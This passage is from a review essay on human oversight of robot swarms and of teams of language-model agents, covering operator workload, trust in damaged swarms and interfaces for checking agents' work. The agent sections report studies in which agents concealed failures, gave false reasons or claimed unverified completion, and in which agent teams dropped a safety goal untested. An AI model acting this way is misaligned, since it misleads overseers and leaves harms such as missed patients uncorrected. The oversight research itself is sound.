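Meyer and colleagues demonstrated this with up to 50 simulated robots and a smaller team in the field. Their claim covers the command and the computation behind it, not how well the operator understands the swarm. The earlier paper on the method, *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), left tests of the operator's mental load for future work. An operator could make the same drawing for five robots or fifty, but might find it harder with fifty to tell why none of them has searched a particular street.

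There is some evidence that group commands keep workload steady as a swarm grows. In studies that Hussein and colleagues reviewed, manual control produced the highest workload, and with scalable control methods neither workload nor the number of instructions changed significantly with swarm size. But operators also have to watch the robots, which can become harder as more are added, even if commanding them does not.

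### One commander and about 100 robots

OFFSET provided a rare test outside the laboratory. At its last exercise, in November 2021, two teams brought swarms of drones and ground vehicles to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the people commanding one of the swarms (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

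The commander worked indoors, without a view of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Vehicles on the same task shared a colour. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, radio link and current task. Recorded or synthetic sounds signalled important events, such as a failed task. The commander launched a prepared mission plan in stages, then gave further orders as the vehicles found things. Printed tags around the town represented clues, explosives and enemy fighters, some of which could disable a vehicle.

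Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software converted these readings into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores (3.1%) reached overload. Adams and colleagues therefore conclude that one person can supervise the swarm.

The average hides large differences between shifts. The percentages below come from their counts:

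| Shift | Vehicles available | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors because of rain | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, during a visit by officials | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after the visit | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00, with network failures | Varied, up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |
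| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

The number of vehicles explains little of this. One of the highest rates came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, and one of the lowest from a shift with about 90 real ones. During the officials' visit, the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible and so began clearing blockages that the vehicles would normally have had time to resolve on their own.

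Several of the worst moments came when the commander did not know the swarm's state. The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled. Later in the same shift, the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes 35 seconds while trying to work out how many vehicles were active, disabled or in need of a new battery. The headset always showed how many vehicles of each type were available, but apparently this wasn't enough. A count of vehicles by reason for returning might have saved the commander some of this work.

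The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It occurred the next day during network and software failures, while the team was switching to only 30 simulated vehicles. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the commander kept giving orders and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." This is an example from a real deployment of the opaque loop described in the second section.

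Choosing vehicles one by one also strained the commander. The software could normally pick suitable vehicles for a task, but at times it might have launched real drones near people on the ground when the commander wanted only simulated ones. Because the commander could not trust the automatic choice at those times, they had to select each vehicle by hand instead of giving one command to the group, and described feeling "red lined".

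### How far to trust the workload scores

The scores have a serious gap for judging the display because Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload without an eye tracker in the headset. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, so that part of the score might not have risen when a commander struggled to find something in a crowded scene. The noise meter also failed for much of the time, and the team replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

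Other errors would have made the scores too high. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly counted as physical effort. At one point in the long overload after the officials' visit, it put the commander's physical workload at 62.8, although the commander was not moving nearly enough for that score. The commanders' own ratings of overall workload averaged 33, compared with 47 for the software. Because there are errors in both directions, the 3.1% is a rough figure.

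The evidence also comes from only two people, who had both helped develop the system and worked on it for four years. It doesn't show whether a newly trained soldier or firefighter could do the same. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders could complete their missions, but they measured workload, not how well the missions went.

### The people behind one operator

"One operator" in these trials means that one person, the commander, gave the swarm its orders. Other people watched for safety, changed drone batteries, ran the computer that passed on the commander's orders, and walked among the landed drones with a device that revived disabled ones. Drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so changing them was constant work in a shift of up to three and a half hours. The team leader told the commander what to do next, and the experimenter relayed messages.

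Taranta and colleagues, who built the other swarm at Fort Campbell, divided the work into five roles:

- The **swarm commander** sets objectives and adapts the mission plan but does not command the vehicles directly.
- The **swarm operator** turns the plan into orders and reports what the swarm finds.
- The **swarm health engineer** monitors the network and fixes faulty robots remotely.
- The **field operations officer** organises launches, recovery, maintenance and safety.
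- **Field support** staff recover the vehicles and prepare them for the next flight.

Taranta and colleagues arrived at these roles through trial and error, giving each person about as much responsibility as one person could handle. In the final exercise, one user controlled 174 vehicles. With one person in each role, that would be about 35 vehicles per person, but field support needed more than one person, so the actual ratio was lower. They expect the field roles to shrink as the hardware improves. The health engineer may be harder to replace, because this person handles the exceptions that group commands don't cover.

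### Planned routes and true swarming

Both OFFSET systems relied heavily on assigned tasks and planned routes. In the system Adams and colleagues studied, a central program passed orders to suitable vehicles, which then planned their own paths. Taranta and colleagues call theirs a swarming system but say that "multi-robot system" is more accurate. The software therefore already held much of what the operator wanted to know, such as each vehicle's task and intended route. A display could show this intent without inferring it from the robots' motion.

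A flock or a honeybee-like colony has no such record. A route planner can specify before launch what a given drone should be doing in five minutes, subject to delays and failures. Predicting this for a flock would require simulating the interactions among the drones, and a gust of wind might change the answer. The drawing-based system of Meyer and colleagues lies in between, because the operator specifies where the swarm should spend its time but each robot chooses its path in response to the others.

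The OFFSET trials are good evidence that one trained person can direct a large fleet through group commands, but much weaker evidence that a person can understand emergent behaviour at that scale, since the commanders seldom had to. An operator needs a display of collective preference when a swarm chooses its own target, even if the swarm has only ten members. That display is unnecessary for a drone product that plans separate routes for ten aircraft, though the operator may need a good map and clear warnings.

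### When the swarm changes size

Swarms rarely stay the same size throughout a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether a change in swarm size affects the operator beyond the effect of the new size itself. They recruited 16 people online for one study and 18 for another. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

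The first study used 4 to 20 drones, with changes of two between clips. The second used 8 to 24, with changes of 4 to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each rating with those for clips in which the number had stayed the same:

| Change from the previous clip | Workload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase (2 or 4 drones) | Usually the same or lower | No clear pattern |
| Small decrease (2 or 4 drones) | Usually the same or higher | No clear pattern |
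| Increase of 8 or more | Little or no difference | Lower |
| Decrease of 8 or more | Little or no difference | Higher |

People tended to find ten drones harder to watch after a clip with twelve than after one with ten. Hunt and colleagues call this workload residue, and say that small increases in the number of drones "ease in" the operator. They suggest that a large jump causes a mental reset, which removes both effects.

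These patterns are tentative because Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests. Another explanation is that people based each rating partly on their previous one. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as a 5 may also give 10 drones a 5, without feeling lingering strain. A drop from 24 drones to 8 would be too obvious for the old rating to have much influence.

The idea of a reset also needs a new test. Hunt and colleagues' third hypothesis in the preprint was that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level. They changed it in the published version to predict that larger jumps would return workload to that level. They report the same results in both versions and conclude each time that the results support the hypothesis, but the results fit only the published one.

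The task differs greatly from supervising a swarm, and the results are more relevant to tracking moving objects than to following collective intent. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a missing drone automatically, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. Seven seconds is also too short for people to tire or plan ahead, and 24 drones is a small swarm.

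Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones gradually where possible and using larger changes to clear residual effects. Adding drones gradually is sensible and has few drawbacks. Large increases are risky, because accuracy fell after them and some participants said they felt panicked. A simpler measure would be for the interface to announce how many drones have joined and show where they are.

### Noticing that a swarm is damaged

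Swarm designers expect some robots to fail and the rest to carry on. The operator has to notice the damage and judge whether the swarm can still do its job, which is difficult when neighbouring robots react to the faulty one. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), one failed drone pulled a simulated swarm off course. Of the participants, 51% identified the part of the swarm containing the fault, but only 11% directly identified the failed drone.

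Faults in a swarm can become easier to notice over time. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), people judged whether faulty robots were affecting a swarm in three successive scenarios. They were right 55% of the time in the first, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. If they had to answer yes or no, 55% is little better than guessing. The paper attributes the improvement to the swarm's accumulating errors, though practice may also have helped. An operator who can't detect a fault until errors build up will find it only after it has done some harm.

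Both papers also tested software that limits a faulty robot's influence. In the first, participants were significantly less likely to report a fault when this software was running, because the swarm stayed closer to its course. The interface should still report the fault, because otherwise the operator may not realise how many robots the swarm has lost until too few are left to compensate.

### Whether trust follows the damage

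Even an operator who knows about the damage may trust the swarm too much or too little. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) had 23 people supervise 256 simulated robots searching for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed, and an on-screen panel reported the failure. Participants could then change the swarm's heading once. They earned ten cents for every target the swarm found.

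| Robots that failed | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Intention to rely on the swarm (1 to 5) | Seconds before changing the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19.1 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26.0 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 28.5 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14.2 |

None of the three measures changed significantly with the amount of damage. However, the ratings drifted downwards, and the pandemic cut the study short, leaving too few participants to detect a small effect reliably. The results therefore do not show that people ignore damage.

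The time participants waited before intervening was also a poor measure of trust. Hamdan and colleagues took a quick change of heading to mean lost trust, but a participant might have seen a better direction. Waiting could mean trust, inattention or a deliberate choice to let the swarm settle. This may be why the delay was almost unrelated to participants' ratings (correlations of −0.01 with trustworthiness and −0.10 with the intention to rely on the swarm).

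A later online experiment did find that people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots had failed, even when the analysis adjusted for how many targets the swarm found (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*). Participants also thought that a damaged swarm was worse at staying together and avoiding obstacles, and that it explored less efficiently.

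This loss of trust is a mistake if the remaining robots can finish the job, because an operator who abandons the swarm wastes a working system. But if the swarm has lost half its robots and more are likely to fail, lower trust is reasonable even though it has found as many targets as before. Capiola and colleagues recommend showing both performance and system health. Showing them separately would let the operator see, for instance, that a swarm is still finding targets at its usual rate but has only 15% more robots than it needs.

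Trust seems to affect what operators do, at least when the swarm gives advice. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, 32 people supervised drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. The experimenters varied how reliable the recommendations were. Reliability affected trust, and trust helped explain how much people relied on the advice. These operators had an easier judgement to make than those in Hamdan's experiment, because each recommendation turns out right or wrong, while a change of heading has no such clear result.

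How a swarm moves may affect people's trust in it less than how well it works. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* reports an experiment with 20 trials in which novices used a swarm that ran an automated cloakroom. The robots moved either in a grid or more freely, with performance held equal. Trust depended mainly on performance and reliability, although the type of motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed.

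One unreliable drone can also lower trust in the others, which researchers call the pull-down effect. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so the effect may be avoidable. Operators can make this distinction when each drone has its own visible record. In a flock, where one robot's error changes its neighbours' behaviour, the interface would have to trace the error to its source before the operator could judge the others fairly.

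### Sharing a swarm between operators

A second operator can halve the number of robots each person watches but adds another source of commands. Before the last OFFSET shift, the two commanders in the study by Adams and colleagues decided to work together, one taking the west side of their part of the town and the other the east. They had 140 real vehicles, more than in any other shift. The western commander had no overload scores and felt that sharing the job had lowered the workload. The eastern commander, whose workload nobody measured, felt that the workload had risen.

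The western commander's low scores are hard to attribute to the second person, because the same commander was not overloaded the previous afternoon either, when working alone with 31 vehicles. Network failures on the shared shift also left long periods with little to do.

The eastern commander's complaint is more useful to a designer. This commander could not always tell whether an event near the boundary resulted from their own orders or their colleague's. Each commander could see the other's orders only after the system had assigned them to vehicles, so the two had to talk to avoid conflicts. The system's log also did not record who had given which order. The previous section proposed tagging the support that an operator creates in a colony. With two operators, the tag would also need to include the operator's name.

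A shared display could show each person's orders while they are still being prepared, at least near a boundary, where two people might send vehicles to the same building. Showing everything everywhere would give both people more to watch. Both screens would also need to show the swarm as it was at the same moment, because differing delays can cause disagreements.

Dividing the work by role, as Taranta and colleagues did, avoids some of these conflicts because only one person commands the swarm. The health engineer can look at individual robots while the operator uses a summary of the groups. But the two displays have to share information. If the engineer takes a faulty drone out of service, the operator needs to know that the group is smaller. An operator planning a long search also needs to know which drones the engineer expects to fail.

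Civilian drone operators face the same problem when several people share a pool of aircraft. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, write this arrangement as m:N, for m operators and N vehicles, and say that how the operators should interact is largely an open question. The ratio alone can mislead because it doesn't show how many aircraft each person has to watch. If two people share 100 drones, each watches 50 when they split the aircraft evenly, but all 100 when they must be ready to take over from each other.

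## Overseeing teams of language-model agents

An interface for a flock of robots has to infer what they are doing from their motion and short reports, whereas language-model agents leave a written record of their plans, their messages to one another and the tools they used. This record is readable but far too long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five specialised agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

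Operators save little time by delegating if they read everything the agents write, but if they read only the answer, they can't tell how the team reached it. The interface still has to summarise the group, but much of what it summarises is now text that the agents wrote about themselves.

### What carries over from robot swarms

As in a swarm, no agent necessarily sees the state of the whole team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which each agent had its own conversation with the underlying model and learned about the others' work only through messages and shared files. The combined product could fail even if every agent finished its own part correctly.

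Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence of a correct result than it seems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, one of whom gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but agents built on similar models may make the same ones, as robots do when their sensors are miscalibrated in the same way.

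Many of the measures used for swarms do not apply to teams of language-model agents. In the drone task, any 60 of the 200 drones could make a quorum, so the operator could learn most of what they needed to know from a count of supporters. In a team of five agents with different jobs, the one with permission to delete files may matter more than the other four together. Forecasting is also harder, because running a team of language-model agents to the end of its task a thousand times would take about a thousand times as much compute as the task itself, whereas simulating a flock's rules a thousand times takes little.

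The written record creates a problem that robot swarms mostly lack. An agent's message that it has finished a job is a claim that may be false, whereas a robot's reported position is a measurement, though perhaps a noisy one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports or gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions. One of the developers in the interviews estimated that the agent's reasons were wrong about 10% of the time and said it sounded very confident every time. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight works today and how it could degrade.

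### What a display could show

Suppose a hospital has five agents move 50,000 appointments to a new database. One coordinates, one copies the records, one checks them, one writes to patients, and one deletes the old database at the end. A display could pick out five things from their record:

| Item | In the example | Where the interface can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move every appointment without losing any | The operator's instruction and each agent's assigned task |
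| Dependency | The deletion has to wait for a complete copy | The task list, and the log of which agent used which files |
| Disagreement | The copying agent reports 50,000 records, the checking agent 49,700 | Statements about the same quantity |
| Unverified claim | "All records copied", with no count to support it | Messages, compared with the results of tools |
| Pending irreversible action | Delete the old database | The tool request, held before it runs |

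The last row makes the others useful, because an operator who opens the deletion request can see that it depends on an unverified claim and that 300 records may be missing. A progress bar would hardly show the missing records, since 49,700 of 50,000 is 99.4%.

The operator can rely on some entries in the display more than others. Software can always hold a deletion request if the agent has no other way to delete anything. Finding two statements about the same quantity usually takes another language model, which may miss or misread one of them. The display should therefore mark which entries come from tool results and which from an agent's own words.

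Someone must also decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Deleting a database obviously does, but so does sending a message to 50,000 patients. Any list of these actions will have gaps, because even a command that looks harmless can overwrite the only copy of a file.

### Three studies of checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether a better summary helps people catch an agent's mistakes. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The interface lists the planned steps, describes each action and keeps screenshots, a record called the trace. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology company.

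In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding runs that failed for technical reasons or ran out of time, the person and the agent together made mistakes in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

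The most common aquarium error, which occurred six times, was small and easy to miss: the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the trace.

Participants also found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. They did not always have a fixed idea of a correct answer. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but decided that was good enough. Others changed the goal after seeing the first results. A display therefore can't determine whether a result is acceptable by checking it against the original instruction, but it can show which choices the agent made without asking.

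The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked off those the agent had met, and added the assumptions it had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether each answer was correct:

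| Summary | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when the answer was right | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The specification did best but took the longest. But each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The gap on wrong answers is also small, at 15 correct judgements out of 23 against nine out of 23.

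Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did poorly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the sequence of steps, but an agent can follow a sensible sequence and still misread a price at one step. The specification left out the process, and some participants felt lost without it. Participants opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

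For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages and average ratings:

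| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People missed as many errors with the new interface as with the old one. They made two more correct judgements with the new interface, both about right answers; with the old one, they had rejected two right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but there were only 13 cases with each, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

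The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were very slightly more confident when the answer was wrong. The sample is small here too, and the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers only just excludes zero.

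Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the trace wrongly showed it as met. In the hospital example, "all records copied" would get a tick because the copying agent had reported it. A tick that appeared only after software had counted the records in both databases would be much stronger evidence, though the study did not test this.

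Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use, when people check less. Even though participants could redo the work, they missed nearly half the errors.

### Finding facts faster

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for people who run many agents for hours at a time. The dashboard shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk gives four views of that agent's run: a feed that separates reasoning from tool use, a timeline, a debugging log and a record of the code the agent executed.

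Eight people used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one recorded run, and an existing dashboard to answer a similar set about another. Zhao and colleagues varied which interface people used first and which run they viewed with it. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

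Eight people is a very small sample, and part of the gap in accuracy comes from one person who scored 50% with the old dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%. The time saving is more consistent, since it appeared in all five types of question.

The study measured how well people look up information. Participants answered factual questions, such as how long the agent had spent on an activity, and the quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information. Nobody supervised a running team or decided whether to stop one. AgentGUI's faster lookups may not improve oversight, since participants in the previous study missed as many errors with a more convenient interface as with a less convenient one.

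In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a language-model "manager" check the agent's work. The manager broke the task into criteria, looked for evidence in the transcript and files, and sent the agent back to work if something was missing. The agent had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. One audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one of the four worker models, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The score recorded only whether the files existed. Such a check could spare the operator from looking for missing work, but someone would still have to judge the files' contents.

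### What builders ask for and what developers do

People who build agent teams want different things from a display. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters at one large technology company, all of whom had built a tool with multiple agents. One wanted to see what each agent knew when it made a decision. Another wanted a log for reconstructing what had gone wrong, including why an agent chose a particular tool. A third cared more that ordinary users knew what the system could not do.

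Participants also disagreed about what form the interface should take. One suggested a group chat for agents that converse and a diagram of arrows for agents that follow a fixed process. Another objected that agents talking to one another doesn't justify giving people a chat window. For the hospital's five agents, a diagram would show immediately that the deletion depends on the copy, while a chat would make it easier to find out which agent first claimed the copy was complete.

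The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who thought that long-term trust requires transparency but that customers first want proof that the system works. As a result, transparency comes late. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to record the exchange that caused the failure, so logging has to run from the start, even if nobody reads the log for months.

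In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who used coding agents in their daily work. The developers oversaw the agents by setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They talked most about the review. They hardly watched the agents, because they had usually broken the work into small tasks that finished quickly.

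Correcting an agent partway through a task often failed. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. A box for sending corrections may therefore give the operator less control than it appears to, and a reliable way to stop and restart the agent could be more useful.

The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing: they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the rest, and tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. Each shortcut saves time but fails in a predictable way. If the hospital's plan reads "count the records, then delete the old database", an operator who approves it may assume that the count took place. An interface could compare the plan with the log of tool use and flag any step with no matching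 action.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one company, and all had experience with agents. The finding that people seldom watch agents live may also not hold for agent teams that work for hours, because an early mistake has much longer to spread.

### When a problem belongs to no agent

Teams of agents can fail in a way that none of their members would alone. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No people took part. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

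No program could meet the goals together. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

Srinivasan and colleagues had either a single agent or a team write a program to detect sepsis. In each team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, all running on the same model. Each combination of model and setup was run about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet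 4.6.

More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second one, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from the same team's record on a different task.

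Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result largely to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a shared problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points and was no longer significant.

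A language model that had been given each run's result labelled these behaviours from the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but seeing the result could still have biased its labels, which would exaggerate how much the behaviours explain. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

The researchers then tried to repair the teams:

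| Change to the team | Effect in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | Some improvement with two models, unreliable overall |
| Review of each coder's work, with or without a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| Safety specification written by the project manager | Modest and inconsistent |
| One coder made safety lead, with authority to change any file | The most reliable single change, but uneven with two models |
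| Safety lead and specification together | Brought the teams into the single agent's range |

The combination also worked well for the recommender, although teams running on Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's, but for most of the newer models the gap between team and single agent was smaller to begin with. All the models came from one developer.

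The safety scores also need careful interpretation, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis and get a perfect score, at four times the permitted cost. The experiment shows that teams gave up more safety than single agents did, but not that the teams' programs were worse overall.

The important detail for an interface is the test that nobody ran. Eight coders could each truthfully report a finished part, and a screen of green ticks would not show that the program misses patients. A log can't reveal a missing action unless the interface also has a list of the actions that should occur, so the hospital's display could add a line such as "Count all records in the new database: no agent assigned". The group chat result is also a warning that letting agents talk more gives the operator more to read without reliably making the team safer.

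### The false sense of control

A dashboard can make this worse by giving people the impression that they are in charge. In a 2026 article, Jeremiah Bohr calls such impressions "governance illusions" because the machines coordinate beyond the reach of effective intervention. He attributes them to a category error. Tools designed for human decisions explain what one decision-maker did, but a team's behaviour arises from exchanges between its members.

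The sepsis teams fit this description well. Each coder could have given an honest and reassuring account of its own work if an operator had asked. The harm came from how the manager divided the job and from the work each coder left to the others.

Bohr's remedy, coordination transparency, is to observe and steer the interactions themselves. It has four components, applied here to the hospital:

- **Interaction logging** records what passes between agents, such as the copying agent's message that it has finished and which agents acted on it.
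- **Live coordination monitoring** looks for patterns as they form, for example several agents relying on a claim that none of them has verified.
- **Intervention hooks** are points where a person or a program can step in, such as the moment before the deletion.
- **Boundary conditions** are limits the team may not cross, such as a rule against deleting anything while the two databases have different counts.

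The argument is theoretical, and the objection behind it also applies to part of the remedy. A person has to follow live monitoring through a display, and their attention is as limited as a swarm operator's. Logging produces more text for people who already can't read what they have. Logging is also harder to arrange when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers an analytical framework for that setting.

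Software can enforce boundary conditions when nobody is paying attention, but they cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. The sepsis teams, for example, broke no rule when they accepted missed cases in exchange for lower costs.

Bohr's argument is strongest for harm that builds up gradually across many exchanges, and weaker for harm that depends on a single act. The deletion of the hospital's database, for example, happens at one moment and through one tool, so an operator can prevent it there without understanding the whole conversation that led to it.

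### Whether the overseer can keep up

Even a well-placed stopping point is useful only if the operator can use it, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when an unusual failure occurs. People who approve one request after another also stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

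They add that careless approval could affect how agents are trained. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success in training, a tired overseer who accepts anything fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later models would then produce more of these summaries, and people would check them even less.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Decades of research on automation have documented lost practice and complacency. The evidence that agents in particular cause them is weaker, and includes developers' accounts of their own experience and early brain measurements of people writing essays with a language model. The training loop is a prediction. The work on oversight is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Samir Passi co-wrote this paper as well as *The Oversight Fallacy* and both interview studies.

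Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the interface could ask people to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or present related actions for review together. They also suggest that employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to measure how many an overseer catches, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Measuring this precisely would also take time, because someone who caught 13 of 24 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

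Passi and Singh place more of the blame on how companies design and sell agents. They argue that effective oversight requires users to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. Agent products emphasise intervention, through pause buttons and approval requests, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Users can then intervene but have no way of knowing when they should, and they may still be blamed when something fails. Better agents do not solve this problem, because people grow complacent when a system is nearly always right.

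### Tying the display to a decision and a means of stopping

A natural reply is that these objections apply only to bad displays. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that any interface can make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. Passi and Singh themselves recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning a few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act.

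One example comes from a biology laboratory that tests agents on videos of fruit flies. The agent has to label when each leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. Before relying on any labels, the lead researcher looks at a plot of the front left and right legs. In a walking fly the two lines should rise and fall in turn, so if they move together, something has gone wrong. The researcher can see this at a glance instead of reading pages of logs, and can use it to decide whether to continue.

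The same laboratory also found that such cues can miss errors. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks right. In another task, an agent was supposed to average the speeds of a group of flies but used the speed of a single fly. The result happened to be close enough to pass, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Cues reveal the failures their designers anticipated, so someone still has to examine some runs in full.

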